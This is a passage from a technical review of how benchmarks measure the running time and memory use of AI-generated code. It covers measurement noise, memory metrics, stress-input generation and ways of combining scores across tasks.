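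They first kept only bugs with a single such test, then dropped tests that can't run repeatedly in one process or that use files or the network. This cut 1,000 bugs to 339. After merging patches that amounted to the same code, they had 262 cases with at least two different correct patches, counting the developer's patch.

For each case, they raised the number of repetitions until the fastest patch took four to eight seconds, typically about 16,000 calls. They then ran each patch in five fresh processes and recorded the instruction count and wall-clock time.

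The researchers ran all of this on a server with 32 cores. They reserved two cores for the container software and one for the operating system, and divided most of the rest into seven groups of four, with one case per group. The operating system could not schedule any other process on a group's cores. They ran only one thread per core, although each can normally run two, so that threads would not compete for a core's private caches.

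Welch's analysis of variance, applied to the logarithms of the measurements, tested whether the patches in a case differed. It compares the spread between the patches' averages with the spread among repeated runs of the same patch, and it allows some patches to be noisier than others. At a threshold of p < 0.05, the test found differences between patches in 110 of the 262 cases using instruction counts and in 91 using wall-clock time.

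At that threshold, about 13 of the 262 cases would show a difference by chance even if all patches were equally fast, so most of the differences are real. Many are tiny, though. The coefficient of variation between the patches of a case had a median of 0.21% for instruction counts and 0.59% for time. In one case the instruction counts varied by only 0.075%, yet the patches fell into two distinct groups that matched two ways of fixing the bug. In another the variation was large but came entirely from randomness in the test. The size of a difference therefore doesn't reliably show whether it is real, and a real difference of 0.075% is too small to matter to anyone running the software.

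A few differences were large. For one bug in how the astronomy library astropy compared version numbers, the fixes from the developer and DeepSeek V4 Pro took 3.97 seconds in the timed loop, Claude Opus 5's took 5.49, and those from GPT 5.6 and Qwen 3.8 Max took 9.15. The slower patches passed every correctness test, but they brought back a heavy software component that the developers had deliberately removed.

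Claude fixed the most bugs, 87.3% of the 339, but its patches ranked third for speed. On the 211 cases that all four models solved, GPT's patches took on average 1.0% less time than the developers' patches, and Qwen's took 0.7% more. Peng, Hu and colleagues describe the speed ranking as nearly the reverse of the ranking by bugs fixed. The speed ranking deserves less weight than the astropy case because less than 2% separates first from last.

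### How much variation is too much

Few testers can reserve cores on a server of their own, and many rent machines in the cloud, where other customers' programs share the hardware. Henning, Vogel and colleagues (2025), in *When Should I Run My Application Benchmark?*, ran one benchmark 2,366 times on Amazon's cloud over several months. The benchmark measures how many records per second a stream-processing application can handle, averaged over 12 minutes after a warm-up. The coefficient of variation of this throughput stayed below 3.7% on both machine types and in both regions they tried. Throughput was about 2% lower around noon than in the early morning, and 2.5% lower on Wednesdays than on Saturdays. Fewer than 0.2% of runs went badly wrong, and the worst reached only 58% of the average throughput.

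They conclude that engineers looking for differences above 5% needn't worry much about when they run a benchmark. Whether that is reassuring depends on the size of the difference. By a standard formula, a tester who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference d needs about

$$n = 2\left(\frac{2.8\,c}{d}\right)^2$$

runs of each program, where c is the coefficient of variation. With c at 3.7%, a difference of 5% takes about 9 runs and a difference of 1% about 215. The median spread of 0.59% that Peng, Hu and colleagues found between patches would take more than 600.

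The low variation was also measured on only one kind of application, and Henning and colleagues warn that others may behave differently. A 12-minute average smooths out disturbances that would dominate the timing of a function lasting a few microseconds. Their data also support the use of fresh environments. When they repeated the benchmark three times on the same rented machines, the median was between 6.4% below and 5.2% above the long-run average in 95% of cases. When they rented new machines for each repetition, the range narrowed to 4.6% below and 4.5% above.

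For ranking models, timing noise may be a smaller problem than the variation between the programs a model writes on different attempts at the same task. *HPCAgent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents that optimise scientific code, measured this variation by giving the same model the same tasks twice. By a version of the formula above, a comparison over 40 tasks can reliably detect a speed ratio of at least 1.3 if the models vary as much between attempts as OSS-120B does. If they vary as much as Qwen3.8-27B, the ratio has to be at least 2.0.

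### Why a speedup may not carry over to another processor

A speedup stays the same on a new machine only if both programs' running times change by the same factor. Henning and colleagues' application handled 21.1% fewer records per second on ARM processors than on Intel ones, but if two programs both slowed down by that much, the comparison between them would not change. Programs that rely on different parts of the processor usually slow down by different amounts.

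Suppose a program spends 8 seconds on arithmetic and 2 on fetching data from memory, and an edit halves the arithmetic time. The total running time falls from 10 seconds to 6, a speedup of 1.67. On a machine with faster arithmetic and slower memory, the original program might spend 4 seconds on arithmetic and 8 on memory. The same edit would then cut the running time from 12 seconds to 10, a speedup of 1.2.

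An edit that speeds up a program on one processor can also slow it down on another. Consider an edit that replaces a 25-cycle calculation with a lookup in a 4-megabyte table. If the table fits in the cache and a lookup takes 10 cycles, the new version is 2.5 times as fast. On a processor with a 2-megabyte cache, many lookups go to main memory. If lookups then average 60 cycles, the new version runs at 0.42 times the original speed. Edits that rely on vector instructions or extra threads can reverse in the same way, because processors differ in vector width and number of cores.

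Settings on a single machine can matter as much as the choice of processor. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), which tests agents on whole applications, timed identical source code for the molecular simulator GROMACS under four combinations of vector and thread settings, all on four cores. Speedups over a fixed reference ranged from 0.289 to 2.123. With the reference's own settings and the runs interleaved on dedicated cores, the speedup was 0.992, close to the 1 expected for identical programs.

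Mytkowicz and colleagues found that the best link order for perlbench differed between the Pentium 4 and the Core 2. Timing the reference solution again on each new machine removes the part of the hardware effect that both programs share, but not the part that depends on the program. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) reports that three repository benchmarks all contain expert-written reference patches that ran slower than the original code in at least one round on another machine.

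## Measuring memory use

Memory use usually varies less from run to run than running time does. Deciding what to count is the harder problem. A tester can read from the operating system how much memory the process occupies, or have the language runtime log each memory request the program makes. For a small Python program, the first figure can be many times the second.

### Resident memory and traced allocations

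An operating system allocates memory in fixed-size blocks called pages. The resident memory of a process is the total size of its pages that are in physical memory at a given moment. A tester can read it from outside the program, whatever language the program is in, and it includes the interpreter and imported libraries as well as the program's own data. *EFFIBENCH* (Huang, Qing and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 1,000 LeetCode problems in Python, tracks memory with Memory_Profiler, which takes such readings throughout a run. If a program starts helper processes, the tester must also count their memory. *DUALVIEW* (2026), which has language models predict a program's measurements without running it, therefore defines memory use over the whole tree of processes.

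The other instrument works inside the language runtime. Python's standard library includes tracemalloc, which records the size and origin of each block of memory that Python allocates and keeps a running total. *Performance analysis of AI-generated code* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used it when comparing programs from GitHub Copilot and three other assistants with human-written ones.

Traced allocations and resident memory differ partly because only resident memory includes the interpreter and its libraries. Suppose these occupy 50 MB, and two programs need 1 MB and 10 MB for their own data. The second program uses ten times as much memory as the first by traced allocations, but only 1.18 times as much by resident memory (60 MB against 51 MB).

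Overhead of this kind probably explains why programs from seven commercial models used almost the same amount of memory in EffiBench. On the 210 problems that all seven models solved, each model's average peak was between 66.90 and 66.99 MB, which is 1.90 times that of the reference solutions. For six of the seven, the worst ratio on any problem was 2.05 or 2.06. The models are unlikely to have chosen data structures that match so closely. A fixed extra load in the runs of generated programs, such as additional imported libraries, would produce this pattern. The ratio would be about 2 for programs with almost no data of their own and would fall towards 1 as the data grew. If this explanation is right, the 1.90 ratio is mostly a result of the test setup.

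Garbage collection, the automatic freeing of memory a program no longer needs, adds to the difference between traced and resident memory. Python frees most objects as soon as nothing refers to them, but objects that refer to each other in a circle stay in memory until a collector runs, and both measurements include them until then. When Python frees an object, the traced total drops immediately, but resident memory may stay high because Python keeps the pages for later use.

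Native libraries, usually written in C, can allocate memory without going through Python. The tracemalloc module misses that memory unless the library reports it, as the numerical library NumPy does for its arrays. The traced figure can also be higher than resident memory. When a program creates a large array of zeros, tracemalloc may count its full size at once, while the operating system adds pages to resident memory only as the program writes to them.

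Resident memory is better for judging whether a program will fit on a machine, but traced allocations are better for comparing two pieces of Python code because they leave out most of the memory use that the programs have in common. *Correctness isn't Efficiency* (Rajput, Song and colleagues, 2026), a study of how memory use varies among correct programs, uses tracemalloc for this reason and counts only allocations made by the generated code.

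### Sampling and the cost of tracing

Sampling memory use at intervals can miss a short spike. Measuring the peak doesn't require sampling, because tracemalloc stores the highest total it has traced, but plotting memory over time does.

For SWE-Opt, the benchmark of expert optimisations to Python data libraries, Sarıkayak and colleagues take peak memory directly from tracemalloc. For the memory curve, they aim for 60 readings per call, spaced 0.2 to 50 ms apart. They set the interval by timing the old version of a function and use the same interval for the new version. If the old version takes 600 ms, they read memory every 10 ms. A new version that is a hundred times as fast takes 6 ms and could finish between two readings. Tracing slows the call, so some readings may still fall within it, but the curve for a much faster function can have very few points.

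Sampling memory at very short intervals can inflate the measured differences between programs. Rajput and colleagues normally take a reading at each executed line of the program. When they sampled every 0.1 ms instead, their measure of how much programs differ rose by 46%, and when they sampled every 2 ms, it rose by 10%. They attribute the increase to brief fluctuations from the memory allocator and garbage collector. However, reading line by line misses memory that a single line allocates and frees, such as a sorted copy of a list from which the program needs only the first item.

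Tracing also changes the run it measures. It adds work to every allocation, which particularly slows programs that create many small objects, and the tracer's records take up resident memory. Testers should therefore measure running time without tracing. Sarıkayak and colleagues time the function first, with the garbage collector switched off, then switch the collector back on and trace one more call.

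### Peak, integral and time-weighted average

Let m(t) be the memory in use at time t in a run that lasts T seconds. Benchmarks reduce this curve to a single number in different ways:

$$M_{\text{peak}} = \max_t m(t), \qquad M_{\text{integral}} = \int_0^T m(t)\,dt$$

$$M_{\text{weighted}} = \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \max\bigl(0,\; m(t) - m_{\text{base}}\bigr)\,dt$$

Peak memory is the highest point on the curve of memory use over time. The memory integral, which EffiBench calls total memory usage, is the area under that curve, in units such as megabyte-seconds (MB·s). SWE-Opt's time-weighted memory usage is the curve's average height above a baseline, which is the memory already in use. Both benchmarks estimate areas from their memory readings with the trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring readings with straight lines.

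The table applies all three to two programs, A and B, and to a slower variant of each, with a baseline of zero:

| Program | Peak (MB) | Integral (MB·s) | Time-weighted (MB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 100 MB for 1 s | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B: 400 MB for 0.2 s, then 10 MB for 0.8 s | 400 | 88 | 88 |
| A at half speed: 100 MB for 2 s | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| B with one more second at 10 MB | 400 | 98 | 49 |

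A has a lower peak than B but a higher integral. On a machine with 256 MB free, only A can finish. Which program costs less depends on the contract, since cloud providers often charge for either configured or consumed memory, as Rajput and colleagues note. If the customer pays for consumed memory, B costs less, at 88 MB·s against 100 MB·s for A. If the customer has to reserve a fixed amount for the whole run, B costs four times as much as A because it needs 400 MB for a second.

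Running A at half speed doubles its integral without increasing its peak memory. EffiBench reports that on the 210 shared problems, GPT-4's programs had on average 6.17 times the integral of the reference solutions. They also took 3.06 times as long and had 1.90 times the peak memory. Those two factors multiply to 5.8, close to 6.17, so the integral adds little information beyond running time and peak memory.

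Dividing by time removes this effect, so A has the same time-weighted usage at either speed. But the average can improve when the program gets worse. The last row of the table shows program B with a useless extra second at the end, which nearly halves its time-weighted usage, from 88 MB to 49 MB.

Subtracting a baseline excludes the interpreter's own memory, but it can produce enormous ratios when a new version allocates almost nothing. Across the SWE-Opt tasks with a detectable change, the experts' edits cut peak memory by an average factor of 171 and time-weighted memory use by a factor of 619, while the average speedup was 15.5. A few extreme tasks can dominate such averages, so the share of tasks with an improvement is more informative. The experts reduced peak memory in 70.6% of tasks. Sarıkayak and colleagues also tested three models as agents that could explore the code and run commands,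 and told them to reduce both peak memory and running time. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 detectably reduced peak memory in any task, and it did so in 2.0% of them.

### Trading memory for time

Programs can often save time by using more memory. Suppose a program has to check whether numbers up to 100 million are prime. It can divide each number by smaller ones, which takes up to 10,000 divisions and almost no memory. Or it can first build a table that marks every prime, then check each number with one lookup. At one byte per number, the table takes 100 MB. Using one bit per number cuts this to 12.5 MB but adds a few instructions to each lookup. A cache of earlier results also trades memory for time. It grows with each new input and saves time only when an input repeats.

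The best choice depends on the number of questions and the memory available, and a single score accounts for neither. A program that holds 10 MB for 10 seconds and one that holds 100 MB for 1 second both have a memory-time integral of 100 MB·s, but the first takes ten times as long and the second can't run on a device with 64 MB of memory. PerfArena, by Rua and colleagues, avoids this problem by ranking models separately for running time, peak memory and energy.

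Some programs waste memory without gaining any speed. One EffiBench problem is to count the arrangements of the numbers 1 to n that have exactly k pairs in the wrong order. GPT-3.5 Turbo's program filled a table with a row for each number up to n and a column for each count up to k. Each row depends only on the one before it, so the reference solution keeps just two lists of about k entries, and its memory grows with k instead of n × k. Huang and colleagues report that the generated program's memory use, integrated over its running time, was 70.62 times the reference's. Most of that factor probably came from a longer running time, because no correct program from this version of the model had a peak memory use more than 2.05 times the reference's.

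A benchmark with one reference solution per task can treat a slow program that uses little memory as a bad program. *BEST* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is designed to score both time and memory use fairly. Its benchmark has 440 programming tasks, each split into subtasks that differ in difficulty and in their limits on time and memory. A program that passes one subtask can fail another with a tighter memory limit. For each subtask, experts wrote several strong reference solutions that balance speed and memory use differently. Separate C++ and Python versions of the benchmark are on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets.

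Shen and colleagues score models with dual@k, which measures both kinds of efficiency in the generated code. The 50 models they tested often struggled to write efficient code and were especially weak at reducing memory use. The SWE-Opt agents had the same weakness on a very different kind of task, which makes it less likely that either result is due to its benchmark's choice of problems.

### Comparing the shapes of memory curves

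Memory use can grow differently in two correct programs for the same task. Rajput and colleagues give the example of finding the largest number in every window of k neighbouring items in a list. One solution copies every window before it looks for the largest numbers. For a list of 100,000 items and windows of 1,000, the copies hold about 99 million references, or some 790 MB at eight bytes each. The other solution moves along the list and stores at most 1,000 positions at a time, plus the answers.

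To measure such differences, they had eleven models from 2025 or earlier write five programs for each problem in the BigOBench and CodeContests collections. They kept the programs that passed the public tests and traced their memory on up to ten further tests. They subtracted the first reading from each trace, replaced every later reading with the highest so far, and divided by the peak, which produced a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and never falls.

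They then compared the curves in pairs with dynamic time warping, which stretches or compresses the time axis of two curves until they match as closely as possible. The distance between two programs is the average gap that remains, from 0 for identical shapes to 1. For example, if one curve jumps from 0 straight to 1 and another goes through 0, 0.5 and 1, the ends match and the middle point is 0.5 away from both points on the first curve, so the average over the three steps is about 0.17. A model's instability score is the average distance between its correct programs for the same problem.

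Instability usually rose with temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. On BigOBench, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.95 increased GPT-4o's pass@1 from 68% to 80% and its instability from 0.0042 to 0.0072. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved more problems, and its instability rose only from 0.0026 to 0.0032. On CodeContests, Claude's instability was slightly lower at the higher temperature.

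No model scored above 0.014 on either collection, so the scaled curves differed on average by less than 1.4% of the peak, though Rajput and colleagues call the divergence substantial. Individual pairs of curves differed much more. Scores also varied between measurements of the same model. On BigOBench at a temperature of 0.7, o4-mini scored 0.0109 in the main results and 0.0045 in the test of sampling settings, a larger difference than that between most models.

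The method also removes differences that matter in practice. Dividing by the peak gives a program that grows steadily to 1 MB the same memory curve as one that grows steadily to 1 GB. Rajput and colleagues consider this an advantage, because the peak varies with the size of the test input much more than the shape does, but the peak determines whether a machine runs out of memory. Time warping also removes most differences in timing. A program that takes all its memory at the start and one that takes it all at the end have a distance of 0, because stretching the time axis makes the two jumps coincide.

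Rajput and colleagues suggest generating several correct programs and keeping one whose memory-use curve is close to the others. This favours typical programs, which don't necessarily use the least memory. If four of five programs fill a large table and the fifth uses two short lists, this rule may well reject the fifth as an outlier.

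## Test inputs that expose slow programs

Even careful measurements of time and memory depend on the inputs. Most correctness tests use small inputs, partly because developers run them often. Software projects usually require these tests to be quick and keep performance tests separate, according to *SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 498 optimisation tasks from Python libraries.

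Suppose two programs count how often each item occurs in a list of n different items. One scans the whole list again for every item, which takes about n² steps. The other goes through the list once and keeps the counts in a hash table, which takes about n steps. At 100 million steps per second, they compare as follows:

| n | Repeated scans | Single pass |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 steps, 0.16 microseconds | 4 steps, 0.04 microseconds |
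| 100,000 | 10 billion steps, 100 seconds | 100,000 steps, 1 millisecond |

The difference in running time is obvious without statistics at n = 100,000, but at n = 4 both times are so short that noise and program startup time hide it.

### Why large random inputs can fail

A bigger input doesn't always make a program run longer. Liu and colleagues give the example of a function that checks whether a number is prime by trying possible divisors up to its square root. The function usually stops early on a large random number, because half of all whole numbers are even and fail at the first division, and about 88% have a factor below 100. The right stress input is a large prime, since a prime near a trillion requires about a million divisions.

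As with insertion sort, the order of the data can matter as much as its size. A quicksort that always splits a list at its first item makes about 2.3 million comparisons on a shuffled list of 100,000 items, but about 5 billion on a reverse-sorted list of the same length.

*TRACE* (Gong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models translate programs between languages. Two models translated a C++ program for finding the greatest common divisor into Python, and both translations took 0.02 seconds on small tests. Given 2,147,483,647 and 2,147,483,629, one still took 0.02 seconds, but the other took 11.20 seconds because it had an essential halving step outside the loop instead of inside it.

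### EvalPerf's scalable generators

A language model can't simply write out a list of a million numbers, because the list would exceed the amount of text it can handle. For EvalPerf, Liu and colleagues have a model write a short program that generates the input:

1. They give the model a correct solution and two worked examples. In the examples, the answer first works out the input format, the time and memory complexity and the kind of input that would strain the solution, and then gives the generator.
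2. The model writes 16 generators per task. Each takes a number called the scale, and a larger scale should produce a more demanding input. For the primality task, the generator counts down from the scale until it finds a prime.
3. They start with a scale of 2 and double it each round, running the inputs on correct solutions collected from 21 models. They stop when an input reaches 20 seconds or 16 GB on any solution, and they discard generators that don't work.
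4. They keep a task only if every solution executes more than 10,000 instructions and the solutions fall into at least four groups by instruction count.

Doubling the input size takes it from 2 to over a million in 20 rounds, and nobody has to know in advance how fast the running time grows. But the slowest solution limits the input size for all the others. If one solution computes Fibonacci numbers by plain exponential-time recursion, the doubling has to stop at around the 32nd number, which an efficient solution can compute in about 32 additions.

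To measure the gain, the researchers compared their inputs with those of EvalPlus, which adds many correctness tests to HumanEval and MBPP. They started from 342 tasks with at least ten correct solutions. With the most demanding EvalPlus inputs, 204 tasks passed the instruction threshold, and 25 of those also had four speed groups. With the new inputs, 271 tasks passed the threshold and 121 of those had four speed groups, 4.8 times as many. The instruction threshold is very low, since printing "hello world" takes about 10,000 instructions, which a modern processor executes in microseconds. The increase from 25 to 121 is better evidence than the increase from 204 to 271, because it shows that the new inputs separate fast solutions from slow ones.

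### COFFE's checks on valid inputs

A generator can also produce inputs that the task doesn't allow, such as three side lengths that don't form a right triangle. STGen, the method Peng and colleagues developed for COFFE, therefore starts with the rules for valid inputs.

First, a model adds checks to a known correct solution, one at a time. A check might require that n is positive, that a list does not exceed a certain length, or that two inputs are compatible. If a new check fails on the existing correctness tests, STGen removes it and the model tries again. The researchers call the finished set of checks a contract.

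The model then writes code that builds long inputs. For a single function, the code can be one Python expression per argument, and an expression of about 50 characters can produce a list of a million random numbers. Some programs read their input line by line, and the first line may determine how many more lines follow. For these, the model writes a function that builds the whole input. STGen runs the solution with its checks on each new input, so an invalid input causes an error before the long computation starts.

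The checks can be wrong too, because the short correctness tests don't cover every valid input. If a check rejects more than five generated inputs, a model decides whether the check or the inputs need to be rewritten. For each problem, COFFE generates 20 tests and keeps the five with the highest instruction counts.

About 99% of STGen's inputs ran without an error on the known solution, compared with 84% to 87% for functions and 65% to 95% for whole programs under three simpler prompting methods. To test whether the inputs separate fast programs from slow ones, Peng and colleagues ran 20 Llama 3.1 solutions to each problem and calculated the coefficient of variation of their instruction counts. A higher value is better here because it reflects differences between programs rather than noise. For functions, the coefficient rose from 19.05% with the original tests to 27.26% with STGen's inputs,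 but for whole programs it rose only from 15.73% to 17.60%.

STGen improves the validity of test inputs much more clearly than it improves their ability to expose slow programs. A contract excludes forbidden inputs but doesn't help find inputs that make a program slow. A million random numbers are a valid input for a sorting program, but they won't trigger quicksort's worst case.

### Searching for a program's weak spot

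Wedge, a method from Yang and colleagues, looks for inputs that make a particular program run slowly. A model can easily recognise that a sorting routine deep inside a program will be slow on a reverse-sorted list, but it is much harder to work out what the user has to enter so that the list arrives in that order. Wedge has the model describe the slow condition and uses an automatic search to find an input that meets it.

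A program can take much longer on one input than on another of almost the same size. In one contest problem, the program is given a, b and c and must decide whether there are non-negative integers x and y with ax + by = c. One C++ solution tries values of x and y up to 10,000 in two nested loops. With a = b = 1 and c = 9,999, it finds an answer in the first pass of the outer loop. With a = 2, b = 4 and the same c, it keeps searching because there is no answer, since the left side is always even.

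Wedge first runs the program on existing tests and picks two similar inputs that lead to very different instruction counts. It then gives the model the number of times each line ran on each input, and the model writes conditions that would explain the difference, which Yang and colleagues call performance constraints. The model then adds these conditions to the program as if-statements.

The researchers then run a fuzzer, a tool that tries many slightly altered inputs on a program and keeps those that reach new parts of the code. An input that meets a constraint enters the new if-branch, so the fuzzer keeps it and alters it further. Standard alterations, such as flipping single bits, would usually break the input format, so the model also writes code to alter inputs while keeping the format valid. The search takes an hour per program. The researchers discard an input if a model-written validator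 rejects it or if more than 5% of the known correct solutions disagree about its output. Of the remaining inputs, they keep the ten that run slowest on each program.

Across 33,020 C++ programs, Wedge's inputs made programs execute 84.5% more instructions on average than EvalPerf's inputs, and they were the most demanding of all the inputs compared on 59% of the programs. A few extreme cases account for much of the average. Relative to the original contest tests, Wedge's inputs slowed programs by a factor of 363 on average and EvalPerf's by 146, but the medians were 1.65 and 1.63. For a typical program, then, the compute-intensive search slowed it barely more than scaling up the input did. The constraints do contribute, since the same fuzzer without them produced inputs that made programs execute only a quarter as many instructions on average.

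Better test inputs can change how effective a model appears. Yang and colleagues re-evaluated a model from *Learning Performance-Improving Code Edits*, fine-tuned to speed up C++ programs. The share of programs it improved by at least 10% in instruction count rose from 4.4% on the original tests to 30.4% on the new ones. When improvement was measured by running time, the share rose only from 56.5% to 60.9%.

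For TRACE, Gong and colleagues have GPT-4o write several input generators instead of using fuzzing. They measure the inputs from each generator, then show the model the two best generators with their measurements before it writes more, repeating this up to five times. They rank inputs separately by time and by peak memory, because the slowest input isn't always the one that needs the most memory. The resulting tests take 8.9 times as long as the original ones on average and use 3.4 times as much memory.

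### Re-examining four benchmarks

In July 2026, Le and colleagues tested whether existing benchmarks can detect a faster program. They took 1,538 Python tasks from EffiBench, EvalPerf, Mercury and ENAMEL, which is based on HumanEval. Each task has a reference solution and a second solution that the researchers treat as faster. EffiBench and Mercury normally time a program once, EvalPerf five times and ENAMEL six. The researchers ran both solutions 30 times on the benchmarks' own tests, using an otherwise idle desktop computer, and compared the running times using the Mann–Whitney test with a significance threshold of 0.05.

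| Benchmark | Tasks | Second solution significantly faster |
|---|---|---|
| EffiBench | 1,000 | 56 (5.6%) |
| ENAMEL | 164 | 11 (6.7%) |
| EvalPerf | 118 | 16 (13.6%) |
| Mercury | 256 | 11 (4.3%) |
| All | 1,538 | 94 (6.11%) |

If the two solutions in every pair were equally fast, about 77 of the 1,538 comparisons would still be significant by chance. But 92 of the 94 significant differences were large by the study's measure, meaning that the second solution was faster in at least 74% of all pairings of one of its runs with one of the first solution's. With 30 runs of each solution, chance would rarely produce differences that large, so nearly all of the 94 are probably real.

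The other 1,444 tasks include some where a run timed out and some where the second solution failed a test that the reference solution passed. EffiBench's second solutions are also an odd choice, because GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote them and EffiBench used them as code to evaluate, not as optimised versions. But leaving EffiBench out hardly changes the result, since 38 of the remaining 538 tasks (7.1%) show a significant gain.

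To find out why so few differences appeared, two of the researchers compared the code in a sample of 308 of the 1,444 tasks. They found no real performance change in 99. In 15 of these the two solutions were identical, in 80 the only change was a cleanup, such as renaming variables, and in 4 a built-in function replaced a hand-written loop. Those four are debatable, because Python's built-in functions often run faster than loops. One Mercury solution labelled as more efficient only puts the same conditions in a different order. Mercury's labels come from recorded running times, so noise probably explains this label.

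The other 209 solutions contained a change that should make them faster, but the tests didn't show a speedup. Of these, 183 used a different algorithm and 26 used a different data structure. In one ENAMEL task, for example, the program must check whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The reference solution tries every triple, which takes O(n³) time, while the second solution takes O(n²). The longest list in the tests has six numbers, which makes only 20 triples, too few to show the difference.

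Le and colleagues then built their own test generator from three model-driven components. The first writes ten tests per task, the second identifies why any of them fail on the reference solution, and the third repairs the failing tests. For a function that finds the longest stretch of text without a repeated character, the original tests use at most ten characters and the new ones use up to a million.

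They tried the new tests on 1,345 tasks: the 209 with hidden changes and the 1,136 that they hadn't checked by hand. The second solution was now significantly faster in 24.01% of the tasks with tests written by DeepSeek-V3.1 and in 25.43% with tests written by GPT-4o. With COFFE's method, run with the same two models, the figures were 2% and 0.45%, although this comparison comes from the developers of a rival method.

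Even among the 209 tasks with a promising change, the new tests revealed a gain in fewer than half. The researchers had judged these changes by reading the code, so some may bring no benefit in practice. In other cases the generator failed, as when it tested a helper function that the second solution doesn't have and so couldn't compare the two.

A benchmark with weak tests can also make models look much more alike than they are. With the original tests, programs by Claude Sonnet 4.5 were significantly faster than the reference solutions on 9.8% of all tasks, compared with 6.2% for GPT-4o mini and 5.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. With the tests written by GPT-4o, the figures were 45.4%, 26.1% and 17.0%.

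### Do extreme inputs resemble real use?

A stress input can be valid even if no user would ever enter it. On 100,000 items, a program that takes 100·N steps is a thousand times faster than one that takes N² steps, but it is slower on fewer than 100 items. If every real input has 20 items, the program that is faster on the stress test will be slower in actual use.

People who build benchmarks for processors and databases take this objection seriously. In *SPEC CPU*, Madhav, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe choosing workloads for the latest version of the standard processor benchmark. They prefer real data and rely on each program's developers and users to suggest it. They dropped one data-storage program late in the process because its workload used abnormal amounts of memory bandwidth and decompressed the same data repeatedly, unlike the program in normal use. *Finding Performance Issues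 in Database Systems by Exploiting Dormant Code Paths* (2026) uses two standard sets of business queries because slowdowns matter most in common workloads, whereas a crash can be serious in any workload. Developers generally accept an optimisation that speeds up common workloads even if it slows down rare ones.

The objection is weaker when users can't be trusted, because someone who wants to overload a server will look for the input that takes longest. *ShadowProbe* (2026) searches for such weaknesses with methods much like EvalPerf's. A model writes several generators of worst-case inputs, each with a size setting, and the tool scores them by how fast the measured running time grows. Stress inputs are also the right choice for comparing how two algorithms scale, but they are a poor basis for estimating how much time a typical user will save.

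Realistic workloads can reveal large differences too, if someone knows where the program is slow. For SWE-fficiency, Ma and colleagues wrote a workload by hand for each task, based on the developers' discussion of the optimisation. They compared the hand-written workloads with ones that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote after seeing the expert's edit. The hand-written version showed a larger gain from the edit in 76% of cases, and 47% of the model's workloads showed no significant gain. This comparison favours the hand-written workloads, because the benchmark includes only tasks where those workloads had shown a clear speedup.

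It is also easy to optimise too narrowly for a single workload, even a realistic one. Ma and colleagues saw models write edits that depended on the exact array shapes or data types in the workload, so a slight change to the input would have removed the speedup. Madhav and colleagues guard against this by giving many of their programs several workloads.

SWE-Opt combines realistic inputs with systematic variation. Sarıkayak and colleagues use the developers' discussions and code changes to identify when an optimisation should help. They then vary the function's settings and the data's size, type and other properties, such as the number of duplicates or missing values, and test the combinations. An edit that helps only on long tables without missing values shows a gain only in those combinations.

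## Scores that combine correctness and speed

An evaluation with 100 tasks and ten programs per task produces up to a thousand running times for each model. Some are missing because the program gave a wrong answer or reached the time limit. To rank models, testers have to reduce these results to one number, and different rules for doing this can put different models first.

### Averaging speedups

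The most obvious rule is to average the speedups, and Liu and colleagues warn against it with a small example. Suppose model A's programs take twice as long as model B's on 99 tasks and a hundredth of the time on one. A's speedup over B is then 0.5 on 99 tasks and 100 on the last. The three common kinds of mean disagree about the result:

$$\text{arithmetic mean} = \frac{99 \times 0.5 + 100}{100} = 1.495$$

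$$\text{geometric mean} = \left(0.5^{99} \times 100\right)^{1/100} \approx 0.53$$

$$\text{harmonic mean} = \frac{100}{99 \times 2 + 0.01} \approx 0.51$$

A is about 50% faster than B by the arithmetic mean, although it is slower on 99 of the 100 tasks. B's speedup over A is 2 on those 99 tasks and 0.01 on the last, so its arithmetic mean is 1.98, and each model is faster than the other on average. The geometric mean can't produce this contradiction, because swapping the models changes A's mean speedup over B, 0.53, into its reciprocal, about 1.9.

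The arithmetic and harmonic means can each equal the ratio of total running times. If B takes one second on every task, it finishes all 100 in 100 seconds while A takes 198.01, and the ratio is the harmonic mean. If A takes one second on every task, it finishes in 100 seconds while B takes 149.5, and the ratio is the arithmetic mean. A is faster overall in the second case because the last task takes up two thirds of B's time. Benchmark designers seldom know how much each task would matter in real use, which is a good reason to prefer the geometric mean. If A were a million times as fast as B on the last task instead of a hundred times, the geometric mean would rise only to 0.58, but the arithmetic mean would rise to about 10,000.

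Counting wins also limits the influence of any one task. *Chiseling Out Efficiency* (2026), which trains models to write faster code, reports the share of tasks on which one model's fastest program beats another's. Model A would win 1% of the tasks, but it would also win 1% if it were only 0.1% slower on the other 99, a difference that could easily be noise. The paper also reports the arithmetic mean of the speedups.

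Peng and colleagues' results for COFFE show that average speedup can be misleading for real models. On whole programs, Mixtral 8×7B had the highest average speedup over the best reference solution, 1.43, but it solved only 22.9% of the problems and beat the best reference on 8.5%. Llama 3.1 405B solved 89.1% and beat the best reference on 46.5%, but its average speedup was 0.90. Each model's average covers only the problems it solved, and a few very large speedups probably account for Mixtral's lead.

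### Beyond: a position among human solutions

Benchmark designers have therefore looked for scores with a fixed range, so that no task can dominate. Du, Luu and colleagues (2024), in *Mercury*, compare each generated program with human ones. They collected an average of 18.4 human solutions for each of 256 LeetCode problems and timed them in the same environment as the generated programs. If the human times for a task run from r_min to r_max, a correct program with running time r scores

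$$p = \frac{r_{\max} - \operatorname{clip}(r,\, r_{\min},\, r_{\max})}{r_{\max} - r_{\min}}$$

The clip function replaces a time outside the human range with the nearest end of the range, so p always lies between 0 and 1. A program that fails any test scores 0. The benchmark's score, Beyond, is the average of p over all tasks and all generated programs.

The formula for p gives the program's position on a linear scale from the slowest human time to the fastest. Du and colleagues describe p as a percentile, which would be the share of human solutions that the program beats. The two agree only if the human times are evenly spread, an assumption they acknowledge. Suppose nine human solutions take between 1 and 1.2 seconds and a tenth takes 10 seconds. A program that takes 2 seconds is slower than nine of the ten, but its score is (10 − 2)/(10 − 1), or about 0.89. Without the 10-second solution,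 it would score 0.

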